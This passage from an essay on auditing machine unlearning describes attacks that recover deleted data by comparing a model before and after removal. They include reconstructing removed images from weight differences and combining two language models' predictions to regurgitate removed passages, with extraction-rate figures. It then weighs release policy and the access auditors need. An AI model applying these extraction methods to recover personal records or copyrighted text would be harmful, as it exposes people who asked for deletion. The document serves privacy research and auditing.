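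Comparing the model before and after a removal can also expose what the developer removed. WeightWatch, for instance, could identify Harry Potter as the subject of one edit. Other methods recover the removed material itself.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, reconstructed deleted pictures from the weights of image classifiers. They subtracted the weights after deletion from the original weights to estimate the deleted picture's gradient, then adjusted an artificial picture until its own gradient pointed in the same direction. When the developer had removed one picture with a single gradient step, the reconstruction usually showed a recognisable object. When the developer had retrained the model instead, the reconstruction was recognisable only for training sets of 16 pictures or fewer, because the randomness of retraining hides the difference. Removing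 128 pictures at once also protected most of them, though a few were still recognisable.

Someone who sees only the two models' outputs can often work out which class of pictures was removed. Hu and colleagues made ten test pictures for each of ten classes and looked for the class in which the treated model had lost the most confidence. When a whole class had been removed, they identified it in all ten cases for the quick method and in nine for retraining. When only about five pictures had been removed from a class, they identified the class in nine cases for the quick method and in three for retraining.

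They also tried to prevent the leak by adding noise to the treated weights, deleting small weights or fine-tuning on 100 extra pictures. They conclude that protection greatly reduces accuracy, but in their own results, one fine-tuning setting blurred the reconstructions enough to meet the threshold they considered safe and raised accuracy by 17%.

Retraining gives less protection to text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model without a tenth of them. They combined the two models' predictions for the next word:

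log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

When w is above 1, the scores extrapolate past the original model, much as weight extrapolation does. Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 0.20 and another 0.30, and the retrained model gives them 0.05 and 0.40. With w = 2, their scores are 0.05 × (0.20/0.05)² = 0.80 and 0.40 × (0.30/0.40)² = 0.23. The first word now ranks above the second, although it was less likely under the original model, because its probability fell when the documents were left out of training.

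The researchers gave the attack the first part of each removed passage (for TOFU, the question) and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Removed text | Model | Retrained model alone | Original alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
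| General biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Invented patient records | Not stated | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The treated model can therefore help even people who already hold the original. A perfect removal may make the deleted text easier to extract, because it distinguishes that text from the rest. The attack also works for someone who saved the original's word probabilities before the removal but never had its weights. The gain was smaller when the original had memorised the documents thoroughly. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the developer had removed reduced the leak only slightly.

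The biology papers in this test were harmless, and the attack recovers particular passages rather than skills, so the evidence is strongest for personal data and copyrighted text.

### Who should have both versions

An outside auditor needs the model from both before and after the removal to run the most informative tests, but perhaps the public should not have both. The case for restriction is strongest for personal data. A patient who asks a hospital to remove a record from a public model could end up more exposed if people kept the old version and can compare it with the new one. Even if the original is withheld, the new version can still reveal some of what was removed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that an attacker can identify the forgotten class even from a classifier retrained without it, because the model is less confident about reconstructed pictures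 of that class.

When the removed capability is dangerous, the original model is usually a greater risk than the treated one. Anyone who has the original can use the capability directly, and the developer often announces the subject of the removal anyway. If the original is already public, withholding the treated model would do little to contain the danger and would leave honest users without the safer version.

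There is also a good case for open release. Much of the evidence against current removal methods comes from outsiders who could download models such as Zephyr and its RMU version and test them without the developer's permission. If only approved auditors had seen these models, the weaknesses might have taken longer to find, and nobody else could have checked the auditors' work. A reasonable compromise would be to use the same method to remove something harmless, such as invented facts, and publish the models from before and after that removal, while giving auditors private access to the pair for the dangerous capability. Outsiders could then study the method without receiving the dangerous model, though a method that works on invented facts may fail on knowledge learned in pretraining.

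An auditor can have private access to a model without receiving a copy of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes systems that run a model inside a hardware-protected enclave without exposing its weights, and says this is possible on current hardware. An auditor could send tests into such an enclave and receive only the scores. The enclave would have to allow fine-tuning and changes to the weights, or the auditor could run little more than prompt tests.

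### The access an outside auditor needs

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original and treated checkpoints, at full precision | Measuring the edit, interpolation and partial reversal | The auditor can test only the treated model and may miss a weakness |
| Proof that both checkpoints are genuine | Linking the results to the model people use | The developer can submit a safer model than the one it deploys |
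| The forget and retain sets, and private test questions | Checking recovery, damage and new wording | The developer can tune the model to pass known questions |
| Enough computation for repeated fine-tuning and a reference model | Trying strong attacks and separating recovery from new learning | A failed attack may only reflect a small budget |

Proving that the checkpoints are genuine takes two steps. First, the developer should record a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, before it knows who will audit the model or how. A matching hash later shows that nobody has altered the file since, but not that one model came from the other. To establish that, the auditor can rerun the removal on the original model and compare the result with the treated one. Repeating a whole pretraining run would be impractical, but unlearning usually takes far less computation.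 The developer would have to provide its code, settings, data order and random seeds, and the auditor should use the same type of processor and first measure how much the results of honest reruns differ. If the developer keeps the weights private, the auditor also needs evidence that the public service runs the audited checkpoint.

Research on unlearning usually cites two laws, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which give people a right to have their personal data deleted. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who asks a company to remove data from a model receives no proof that the company has done so. A legal duty to delete data may not include a duty to give an auditor the weights and training records, so the auditor should write access to them into the contract.
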